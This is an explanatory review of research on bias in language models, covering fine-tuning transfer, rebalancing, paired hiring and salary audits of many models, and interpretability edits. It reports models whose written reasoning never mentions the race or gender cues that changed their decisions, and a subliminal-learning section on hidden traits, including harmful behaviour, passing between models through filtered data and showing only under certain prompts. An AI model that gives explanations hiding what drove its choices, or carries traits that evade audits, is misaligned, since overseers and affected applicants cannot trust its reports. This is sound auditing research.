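Developers often adapt a general language model to one task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of that task. The bias transfer hypothesis holds that bias from pre-training carries over into the fine-tuned model. If so, removing that bias once, before fine-tuning, would protect every system built on the model. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* using RoBERTa, which is tiny by current standards.

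In Steed and colleagues' first task, the model had to identify a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The data contained more than 400,000 biographies across 28 occupations. Fine-tuned RoBERTa correctly recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones (judged by whether the original biography used "he" or "she"). The researchers then tried to reduce bias in the pre-trained model with an algorithm that estimates which direction in the model's internal numbers corresponds to gender and subtracts it. This weakened the pre-trained model's association between pronouns and occupations. After fine-tuning, however, the ratio for surgeons was still about 1.3, even when they applied the correction at many times its normal strength.

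The fine-tuning data explained far more than the pre-trained model's bias did. In a regression across their experiments, a 10% rise in the share of women's biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in women's true positive rate relative to men's, while a large reduction in the pre-trained model's bias went with a change of only 0.5%. But when Steed and colleagues balanced the fine-tuning data by removing biographies until men and women were equally common in every occupation, the pattern of gaps hardly changed. Biographies of men and women also differ in their wording, and balancing the numbers leaves those differences in place.

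Curation removed a measured bias most clearly in a second task, but only when the model was trained from scratch. The task was to detect abusive comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages, and the pre-trained model wrongly flagged many harmless comments that contained words such as "gay". Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms and fine-tuned the model again. Its pattern of errors barely changed (the correlation with the old pattern was 0.93). It still classified the single word "gay" as abusive, presumably because of how people use the word on the internet. When they trained a model from scratch on the remaining comments, the old pattern disappeared (the correlation was 0.09) and the errors averaged out to zero across terms.

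However, the model without pre-training was right only 67% of the time before any cleaning, compared with 94% for the pre-trained model. The bias also came back when even a small number of mentions were left in the data.

Other research gives more support to early intervention. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes experiments in which developers fine-tuned a model explicitly to reduce bias, then fine-tuned it again on a different task without that goal. The reduction in bias could persist after the second round. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results, since in both cases fine-tuning partly overwrote the effects of pre-training.

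Since 2022, many developers have stopped fine-tuning. Instead they write a prompt, which gives the model instructions and perhaps a few examples but doesn't change its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 7 to 70 billion weights on sentences that mention two workers by occupation, where the model had to decide which one a pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They did this twice, once using the probabilities the model gave to possible next words and once using its answers to a prompt.

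The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. Prompting often made the gaps smaller, for example from an average of 22 percentage points to 10 in the largest Llama model, but the same occupations still leaned towards the same sex. The correlation persisted when the examples in the prompt changed, and none of the debiasing prompts that Sivakumar and colleagues tried worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. They acknowledge that a correlation cannot prove that one bias causes the other. Steed and colleagues had also found a correlation, but the fine-tuning data mostly explained it. Prompting involves no fine-tuning data that could explain the correlation, so reducing bias in the underlying model looks more worthwhile than it did in 2022.

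Sivakumar and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning reduced bias somewhat but preserved its pattern, with correlations above 0.98 for two of the models. This seems to contradict the hiring experiment, where group effects grew several times larger. The results may differ because the tests required different abilities from base models. Sivakumar and colleagues compared the probabilities of possible next words, which base models learn to produce. Wang and colleagues needed base models to read two résumés and follow an instruction, and those models chose almost at random. If this explanation is right, much of the bias existed before alignment training, but the hiring task could not detect it.

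### Balancing outcomes but not groups

Simpler models allow a cleaner test of rebalancing, because developers train them from scratch on a single table of data. In *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021) used the Adult dataset, which holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. Models trained on it predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the data, 24% of people did, and 86% of those were men.

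A model trained on such data tends to miss high earners because it sees few of them. Developers commonly respond by balancing the two outcomes. They can delete low earners at random, duplicate high earners, or create artificial high earners by blending the records of similar real ones, a method called SMOTE. Chakraborty and colleagues tried four versions of these methods with a logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no predictions:

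| | No balancing | Four balancing methods |
|---|---|---|
| High earners found | 42% | 70–74% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 70–76% |
| Impact ratio, women to men | 0.44 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Gap in selection rates | 0.21 | 0.33–0.37 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.24 | 0.34–0.37 |
| Average odds difference | 0.12 | 0.08–0.17 |

Every method found many more high earners but made the first three fairness measures worse. As in the earlier example of balancing outcomes alone, the extra weight on high earners went mostly to men.

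Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that conventional balancing damages fairness, but average odds difference, shown in the last row, improved under three of the four methods. This metric is the mean of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates. The improvement is only limited evidence of fairness, because the gaps can be positive or negative and so can cancel. The average could shrink while the gap in true positive rates grew only if the gap in false positive rates had the opposite sign.

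They then built a better method, Fair-SMOTE. It creates artificial examples until high- and low-earning men and women are all equally common. It also deletes records with suspect labels, using a check related to the paired test. In the Adult data, 11% of records failed this check for sex. Across ten datasets, Fair-SMOTE reduced bias about as well as earlier methods and found more of the favourable cases. So curation can reduce measured bias when it deals with group and outcome together, at least in small tables of data. The proofs discussed earlier show why even joint balancing cannot guarantee this. Steed and colleagues could not fix a pre-trained model by balancing, so the method may not extend to language models.

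### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these forms of curation assume that someone can recognise a harmful example by inspecting it. Subliminal learning is a reason to doubt this. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that never mention it.

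In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such change.

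More serious traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on many other subjects. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's number lists. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate in comparison models. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through school mathematics problems. It largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained no general information about owls that any model could learn.

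Cloud and colleagues also proved that a student's first small step of training moves it towards the teacher, or at least not away. For a student that minimises squared error, the core of the argument is short. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any input, their outputs then differ by about J × d, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. To reduce the squared difference, the student moves its weights in the direction Jᵀ × J × d. The overlap between this move and the teacher's is

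dᵀ × Jᵀ × J × d = |J × d|²

which can't be negative. The subject of the input does not matter. But the two models must start from the same weights, because otherwise they would not share the same J.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect depends on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank sets how many independent directions the addition can have. With 10,000 examples, they found that transmission was strongest at middling ranks, weaker at very low and very high ones, and absent when they trained all the weights.

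In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transmission was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank of 1 named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained named them only 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, however, full training transmitted the preference strongly too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which studies models that can produce images as well as text, also reports that some effect survives full training. These results suggest that LoRA makes subliminal learning much easier but is not necessary for it.

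A second finding by Nief and colleagues has held up better and matters more for testing. They trained one student to favour wolves while its standing instructions described it as ChatGPT. Under the same instructions, it mentioned wolves in 98% of answers. When the instructions described it as Qwen, another model, it did so in only 1%, compared with 9% for the untrained model. A tester who used only the Qwen instructions would have concluded that the training had no effect. Feng and colleagues always tested their number-trained students under the same default instructions as in training, so their results do not challenge this finding.

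None of these experiments tested demographic bias. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues regard favourite animals and trees as simplistic traits. The nearest is a related experiment by Feng and colleagues, in which a student model picked up a preference for Catholicism from a teacher's filtered answers to ordinary questions. They measured whether the student named Catholicism when asked for a preference, not whether it treated Catholic applicants differently. It is unknown whether a tendency to reject applicants from one group could spread in the same way. If it could, a developer who used one model to write training examples for another might pass on the first model's bias even after filtering out every visible sign of it. Feng and colleagues advise anyone auditing such data to consider how developers will train on the data, since the same examples can have a strong effect under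 one set-up and almost none under another.

### The case for working on training itself

Unreliable safeguards are a reason to test finished models. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that they are also a reason to understand training better. It compares AI developers to film-makers who leave mistakes for the editors to correct, and objects that such corrections hide a problem without removing its cause. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied without changing the model.

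Biderman and colleagues are particularly critical of fairness research, calling it largely diagnostic. Researchers measure a bias, try a remedy such as reweighting and measure again, without a theory that predicts the result. Biderman and colleagues set out three goals for such a theory, in order of difficulty: to predict a model's properties before training ends, to intervene when training is going wrong, and to design training that reliably produces the properties developers want. Developers can already predict how a model's overall prediction error will fall as they add data and computing power, and Biderman and colleagues want similar predictions for bias.

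The strongest argument for these experiments is that a test of a finished model can find a difference without revealing its source. In the hiring experiment, comparing models before and after alignment training narrowed the search to one stage, but an employer cannot tell from that whether to ask for different alignment data, different pre-training data or neither. Versions of a model saved throughout training might show when the bias first appeared. Biderman and colleagues suggest that developers could then change the mix of data before training finishes.

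Their critics reply that people are already using these systems and need protection now. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary and want research on training to supplement them. They also acknowledge that they know of no training method that makes an image generator show women in each profession as often as official US employment figures would suggest. Giving women that same share of the training images is not enough to produce this result.

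## Paired tests that change only the signs of a person's group

Outsiders can run a paired test without knowing how developers trained the system. Because the two cases differ only in the signs of a person's group, a consistent gap between the decisions is direct evidence of disparate treatment. The method suits language models well because a tester can send a model as many copies of a résumé as the budget allows, each in a separate request, whereas an employer who received the same résumé under forty names would become suspicious.

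In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues ran an early laboratory version of this test on Claude 2.0, a model from their own company, Anthropic. A language model proposed decisions that people might hand to AI, such as granting a visa or judging a figure skating competition, and wrote a short case for each, with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. The researchers kept 70 of the 96 cases and filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 135 versions of each case, or 9,450 questions in total.

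For every question, the researchers recorded the probability p that the model would answer "yes", the answer meant to favour the person. They converted it to log odds, log(p/(1−p)), because a probability of 95% has little room to rise, whereas log odds have no upper limit. A group's discrimination score is the average difference in log odds between that group and a 60-year-old white man. If such a man had a 50% chance of a yes, a score of +1 would mean a 73% chance for the other group. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial differences shrank when a name replaced the stated race. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal cut the average score to about 0.15, while its answers still correlated at about 0.92 with the originals.

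*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) later pointed out that "yes" was unfavorable to the person in two of the 70 cases, which asked whether to block a caller and whether to suspend an account. Human raters had seen only 29 of the cases. Two errors can't explain the overall pattern, but each one reverses the sign of the result for its case, so testers need to read every case themselves.

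### Building the pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a much larger test of a single decision, asking 14 language models whether to advance a job candidate to a phone screen. A yes-or-no decision is close to what affects an applicant, but it hides any effect too small to change the answer. Scores, salaries and probabilities can show smaller effects, though it is less clear that those effects would matter to anyone.

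Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, choosing employers to resemble the large companies in Kline and colleagues' field experiment. For each advertisement, they invented four matched pairs of candidates, 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender.

The matching must also hold for every later comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage. In a side test, their schedule happened to pair Black names with weaker applications, and Black candidates seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

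Some of the invented candidates should be unqualified, because a test with only strong candidates can miss a system that promotes unqualified members of a favoured group. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, a paper from the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They use AI to write the different versions of each résumé and check that the rewriting has not changed the person's apparent qualifications. But their check relies on the same similarity score that they then test for bias. If the score changes, they can't tell whether the rewriting altered the qualifications or the score is biased, so a human reader would be a better check.

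Each group needs several identity cues. If every Black candidate were called Jamal, testers could not separate the effect of race from the effect of that one name. Gao and colleagues drew names at random from the lists used in studies of human employers by Bertrand and Mullainathan and by Kline and colleagues.

Finally, the prompt must stay the same. Gao and colleagues told every model that it was a hiring manager and must answer with the single word "yes" or "no". They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. They sent each candidate in a separate request, so the two halves of a pair never appeared together.

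### Counting the pairs that split

GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it advanced only the candidate with a white-sounding name, and in 443 only the one with a Black-sounding name. Call these two counts b and c, call the number of pairs in which both candidates advanced a, and call the total n. The gap in callback rates is

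(a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n = (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

The pairs in which both advanced cancel out, so only the split pairs contribute.

Chance also splits some pairs. If names made no difference, each split would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference b − c would then average zero, with a standard deviation of √(b + c), or about 37. The actual difference of 510 is nearly 14 times that. McNemar's test squares this comparison, after subtracting 1 because counts move in whole steps:

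(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

If names made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 10.83 only 0.1% of the time.

The direction of the splits matters more than their number. Another model, GPT-oss-120b, split 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but it favoured the white-sounding name in 1,382 of them and the Black-sounding name in 1,421. Counting only the splits would make GPT-oss-120b look more biased than GPT-3.5-turbo. Many of its splits may be random, since a model can give different answers to identical cases, even at a temperature of zero. Gao and colleagues did not resubmit unchanged cases, so they could not tell how many were random.

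McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each advertisement supplied four pairs. If a model reacts strongly to names for one particular job, those four pairs largely repeat the same evidence, and treating them as independent would make the result look too certain. Gao and colleagues therefore treated each advertisement as a cluster. They drew 6,006 advertisements at random from their list, allowing repeats, kept all four pairs from each, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. The ordinary formula for independent pairs gives the same interval to two decimal places, so clustering hardly mattered here.

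Testing many models makes a false positive more likely. If all 14 models were unbiased, the chance that at least one would appear biased at the 5% significance threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a model's result is significant only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if names made no difference) is below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036.

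Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its place in the list ÷ the number of tests. That result and all those before it count as findings. Like the threshold Kline and colleagues used to flag companies, the method limits the false discovery rate but allows a higher chance of at least one false positive.

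### Results for 14 models

In the table, a positive gap favours white-sounding or male names, and a dagger marks gaps that were not significant after the Bonferroni correction.

| Model | "Yes" rate in race test | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
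| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16† | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37† | −0.03† |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16† | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40† | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14† | +0.11† |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18† |
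| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Only the 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white-sounding names. Each of the 13 later models either favoured Black-sounding names or showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while the later models favoured women or neither gender.

Gao and colleagues suggest that successive rounds of alignment training first reversed the bias that models had learned from human text and then moved them towards neutrality. The later models' preferences match those that Wang and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models when résumés stated race and gender. But the table includes only one early model, GPT-3.5-turbo, so it shows that this model differed from its successors and is much weaker evidence about 2023 models in general. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favoured non-white people, though not significantly for Black people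 when only a name signalled race.

The importance of a gap depends on how often a model advances candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 92% of white candidates and 90% of Black ones, which gives an impact ratio of 0.98. The same gap looks more serious when measured by rejections, because the model rejected Black candidates about a quarter more often. Claude 3 Haiku advanced only 25% of candidates in the gender test, about 22% of men and 28% of women. Men were at a disadvantage, and the impact ratio of 0.79 is the only one in either test below the 0.8 threshold.

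The set-up was also far from a real hiring process. The models saw the employer, job title, location and date of each advertisement, but not the job's requirements. They gave one-word answers, and Gao and colleagues turned off the step-by-step reasoning that some of them normally do first. This could matter, because a small advantage for Black names in hiring scores almost disappeared when Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning on for two models. The tests covered only entry-level jobs. There is also no explanation for why GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test under the same prompt.

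### When the output is a salary

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries from résumés. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public dataset and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Each model read every version twice, once instructed to act as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The fairness-trained role did little to narrow the gap. When the models were told to consider the whole profile, it narrowed the gap significantly only for GPT-3.5, by $321.

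However, the pairs differed in more than names and pronouns. One version of a résumé described Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her) as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the other described Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him) as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Keita and colleagues chose this wording because recommendation letters tend to describe women as warm and men as assertive. But an employer might pay a technical lead more than a people manager regardless of gender.

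To separate the two influences, they made crossed versions of 300 résumés. Some combined a male identity header (name, title and pronouns) with the female-coded wording, and others did the reverse. They could then change the header while keeping the wording fixed, and change the wording while keeping the header fixed. The two effects add up to the whole gap, apart from rounding. The table gives them as percentages of the average salary for the original female versions, with a dagger for effects that were not significant:

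| Model and role | Male header | Male-coded wording | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41† | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19† | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45† | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama, senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
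| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47† | +2.85 | +3.32 |

The header made a detectable difference in four of the eight cases, where it accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap. The wording raised the estimate in all eight. So the evidence that models suggest higher pay for a man because he is a man is weaker than the main result of ten out of ten implies. The wording effect is closer to disparate impact. If real applications describe women in warmer terms, a model that suggests lower pay in response to those terms will disadvantage women even if names and pronouns don't affect its estimates. The size of that effect in practice is uncertain because a language model wrote the phrases and no human raters checked how strongly people associate them with either gender.

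The choice of output can reverse the apparent direction of bias. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points in the callback test but estimated $899 more for the male versions when acting as a recruiter. The wording explains this contradiction, since the male header alone did not raise the salary. DeepSeek's results are harder to explain. Its callbacks favoured women by 2.12 points, yet a male header alone raised its salary estimate by 1.47%. The teams used different prompts and possibly different versions of the model, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that one model could invite more women to interview and also recommend paying them less. An employer who uses a model for both tasks should test both.

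Other changes to the output format make less difference. An earlier study reported that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when scoring them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran followed this up by comparing scores, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and triage. None of the 36 group differences they had planned to test remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. For hiring, further data ruled out a ranking penalty against Black names as large as the biggest one in the aid study. For lending and triage, the test was not sensitive enough to rule out a penalty of that size.

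Keita and colleagues also asked for lists of suitable jobs. The top five jobs often differed between the male and female versions of a résumé, but most of the difference was probably noise. In a small check with GPT-4o-mini, the overlap between male and female lists was 0.53 on a scale where 1 means identical, and the overlap between two answers to the same prompt was 0.52. Testers should therefore submit some cases twice to measure how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

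### More than two groups, and models that act

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, extend paired testing towards agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Their benchmark contains short fictitious profiles of 24 job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. It presents each profile under six names, which signal white, Black and Hispanic men and women. The model returns a decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and a score. Depending on the condition, it must decide directly, reason first, simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or indicate whether it needs more information before deciding. A further condition lengthens the prompt without asking for reasoning, to check whether length alone matters. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models.

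This is only a partial test of agents, because every condition is a single request, no tool runs, and a model that asks for more information receives none. Still, ordinary paired tests ignore requests for information, and a system could burden one group by asking its members for more evidence. In hiring, the benchmark's main model, Claude Haiku, asked for more information about 16.7% of Black women and 8.3% of white women. With only 60 answers per group, differences of this size easily arise by chance (p = 0.78).

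With six groups, a natural measure of disparity is the spread, meaning the highest of a profile's six scores minus the lowest. Even an unbiased model produces some spread, so testers need to compare it with the noise floor, which is how much the answers vary when the same case is submitted again unchanged. (Claude Haiku gave a different score about two thirds of the time.) Comparing the spread of six scores with the difference between two repeated ones would be a mistake, because the spread of a larger set is wider on average even when all the variation is random. For example, two rolls of a fair die differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest of six rolls exceeds the lowest by 4.1.

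Morla and colleagues worked out the size of this error. Let F(x) be the probability that a score falls at or below x. A point x lies within the spread of k scores unless all of them fall on the same side of it, so it lies within the spread with probability 1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ. Adding this up over every x gives the expected spread:

∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ, the expected spread is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six. An unbiased model would therefore appear to have 2.25 times as much disparity as noise. An early draft of the paper reported a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity, but nearly all of it was this artefact. The published version compares the spread across six names with the spread expected from six repeated answers. On that basis, the median ratio was 0.88 across the 23 combinations of model, task and instruction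 with a reliable noise floor, slightly less than noise alone would give.

A small bias might never show up in the spread, yet push the same group down in profile after profile. To detect this, Morla and colleagues shuffled the six group labels within each profile, calculated each group's average score across profiles, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest averages. They repeated this 10,000 times. The p-value is

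(1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one) / (1 + 10,000)

Shuffling scores within each profile breaks the link between score and group without mixing the scores of strong and weak candidates. The measure has to be the gap between group averages, because reordering a profile's six scores cannot change the highest or lowest of them.

Of 34 combinations, four passed this test after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, all of them in hiring. In each, candidates with white men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. One of the four also had an impact ratio of 0.77, because Claude Sonnet advanced 24 of 48 candidates with white men's names and 31 of 48 with Black women's names. Advancing one more candidate with a white man's name would have raised the ratio above 0.8, so the ratio is weak evidence on its own.

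Most of the combinations showed no significant gap, so it matters whether the test could have detected a bias. Morla and colleagues check this with a dummy model that takes 25 points off every candidate with a Black woman's name. Their software must detect this penalty, and it must report zero for a dummy model that ignores names. These checks catch programming errors, but they don't show that the test can detect small biases, because a 25-point penalty is more than nine times the largest significant gap in the real models.

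In their simulations, with 24 profiles and two answers per name, the test detected a penalty on one group 98% of the time when the penalty equalled 0.8 standard deviations of the noise, but only 66% of the time when it equalled 0.5. Vohra and Ravikiran planted smaller disparities in their rankings. They estimated a shift of 0.50 places as 0.48, but their estimate for a shift of 0.10 places had a margin of error that included zero.

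### Real differences in applicants' records

As the Staples and lending examples showed, a paired test misses disparate impact that comes from real differences between groups. Work history can be one such difference. Suppose a screening model rejects everyone who has been out of work for more than a year and accepts 60% of the rest, whatever the name on the résumé. If 30% of women and 10% of men have such a gap, the model accepts 42% of women and 54% of men, an impact ratio of 0.78.

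Testers could uncover the rule by adding career breaks to some résumés. To learn how much it harms women, they would also need to know how common such breaks are among actual applicants. For this reason, Morla and colleagues describe a pass on their benchmark as necessary but not sufficient, and say it cannot replace an impact-ratio audit of real applicants.

Overall results can hide disparate treatment, as the acceptable impact ratio did in Kline and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a model advances 40% of Black candidates and 37% of white candidates with identical records, a gap about the size of the one Llama 3.1 8B showed. If the Black applicants for a job had slightly weaker records on average, the two groups could have equal selection rates, and so an impact ratio of exactly 1, even though a paired test would still reveal the model's preference.

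## What can distort the result of a paired test

A paired test can also mislead about disparate treatment, which is what it measures. A gap may appear under one wording and vanish under another, come from a single name rather than the group it signals, or arise by chance. Models may also answer differently when a prompt looks like a test. Any of these problems can hide a real bias or make one appear where none exists.

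### Cases that are simpler than real ones

Most paired tests give a model a résumé and a short instruction, but an employer's prompt usually contains more. Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured the effect of the extra material in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

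In this simple version, four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) showed racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less in interview rates. Karvonen and Marks then added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gap for one of them, Mistral Small 24B, rose to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had shown almost no bias in the simple version but now showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for written reasoning before the answer removed these gaps, but gaps returned when the prompt also told models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions against bias, and gaps reached 15 points with particular instructions.

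When gaps emerged, they favoured Black candidates and women, as they did in most of the recent models in the callback test. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, so those phrases don't seem to explain them.

A strict acceptance rule could matter because it puts more candidates near the borderline. Suppose a name adds 0.5 to the log odds of an interview. A 95% chance then rises only to 97%, while a 50% chance rises to 62%. A test in which nearly everyone passes can therefore miss a preference that would affect many applicants to a selective employer. This is at most part of the explanation for the gaps, which also depended on unpredictable combinations of details.

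Testers can reduce distortion by using the employer's exact prompt, company details and acceptance rule, and by retesting whenever one of these changes. Even Karvonen and Marks' realistic prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, so their tests may have missed gaps that would appear in a real hiring system.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Removing names from résumés doesn't necessarily hide a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks made anonymous résumés and added one line calling the candidate an active member of a college's alumni technology network. They used two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly white ones in the same cities, Georgetown and Emory. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Colleges also differ in prestige and in the subjects they emphasise, so this preference alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

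Someone reading the models' explanations would not have noticed any of this. In set-ups where the decisions showed a significant bias, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for words about race and gender, and had GPT-4o review it too. They found no mention of either. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a set-up where it interviewed Black candidates and women 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when the signs of the candidate's group changed, but the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A few of those decisions may have changed by chance, but chance cannot explain a gap that large in one direction. Testers should compare decisions and treat a model's explanation of them as weak evidence.

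Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by editing the numbers that pass between a model's layers. At each layer, they averaged these numbers over inputs that signalled one group, did the same for the other group, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction that represents race or sex. The edit is

new v = v − (v·u − b) × u

where v is the list of numbers, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u measures how far v lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the edit, v·u equals b for every candidate, so that direction no longer distinguishes the groups.

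In the four open-weight models, the edit brought every gap below 2.5 points and most below 1. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. The edit also shrank the gap between colleges, although Karvonen and Marks had derived the direction from separate invented cases that did not rely on colleges. This is their best evidence that the models treated a college as a sign of race. An employer who uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't make this edit because it requires access to the model's internal numbers.

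### The form of the question

Vohra and Ravikiran kept the applications the same and changed the form of the question. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction, so they did not find the reversal between scores and rankings reported in the charitable-aid study. How much this result means depends on how small an effect they could have detected.

A test with a 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to pass the threshold and 0.84 to do so 80% of the time). For Vohra and Ravikiran, that gives these minimum effects:

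| | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 (points) | 0.064 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| Ranking of four (places) | 0.251 | 0.132 | 0.232 |

For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the smallest detectable difference was about half a percentage point. These figures do not include the correction for multiple testing. With 36 comparisons, a single real effect would need to be about 1.4 times as large to have the same chance of remaining significant after the correction.

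The test was therefore sensitive for scores and yes-or-no decisions, but much less so for rankings. It also used only 12 applications in each field and very short prompts. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple prompts, so Vohra and Ravikiran's result does not rule out gaps in a realistic set-up.

The order of the candidates had a clearer effect than their race or gender. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest group effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The margin of error is too wide to conclude that order mattered more than race or gender, but a tester who always listed the white candidate first could easily mistake the effect of order for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by rotating the candidates so that each race appeared equally often in each list position and at each level of quality.

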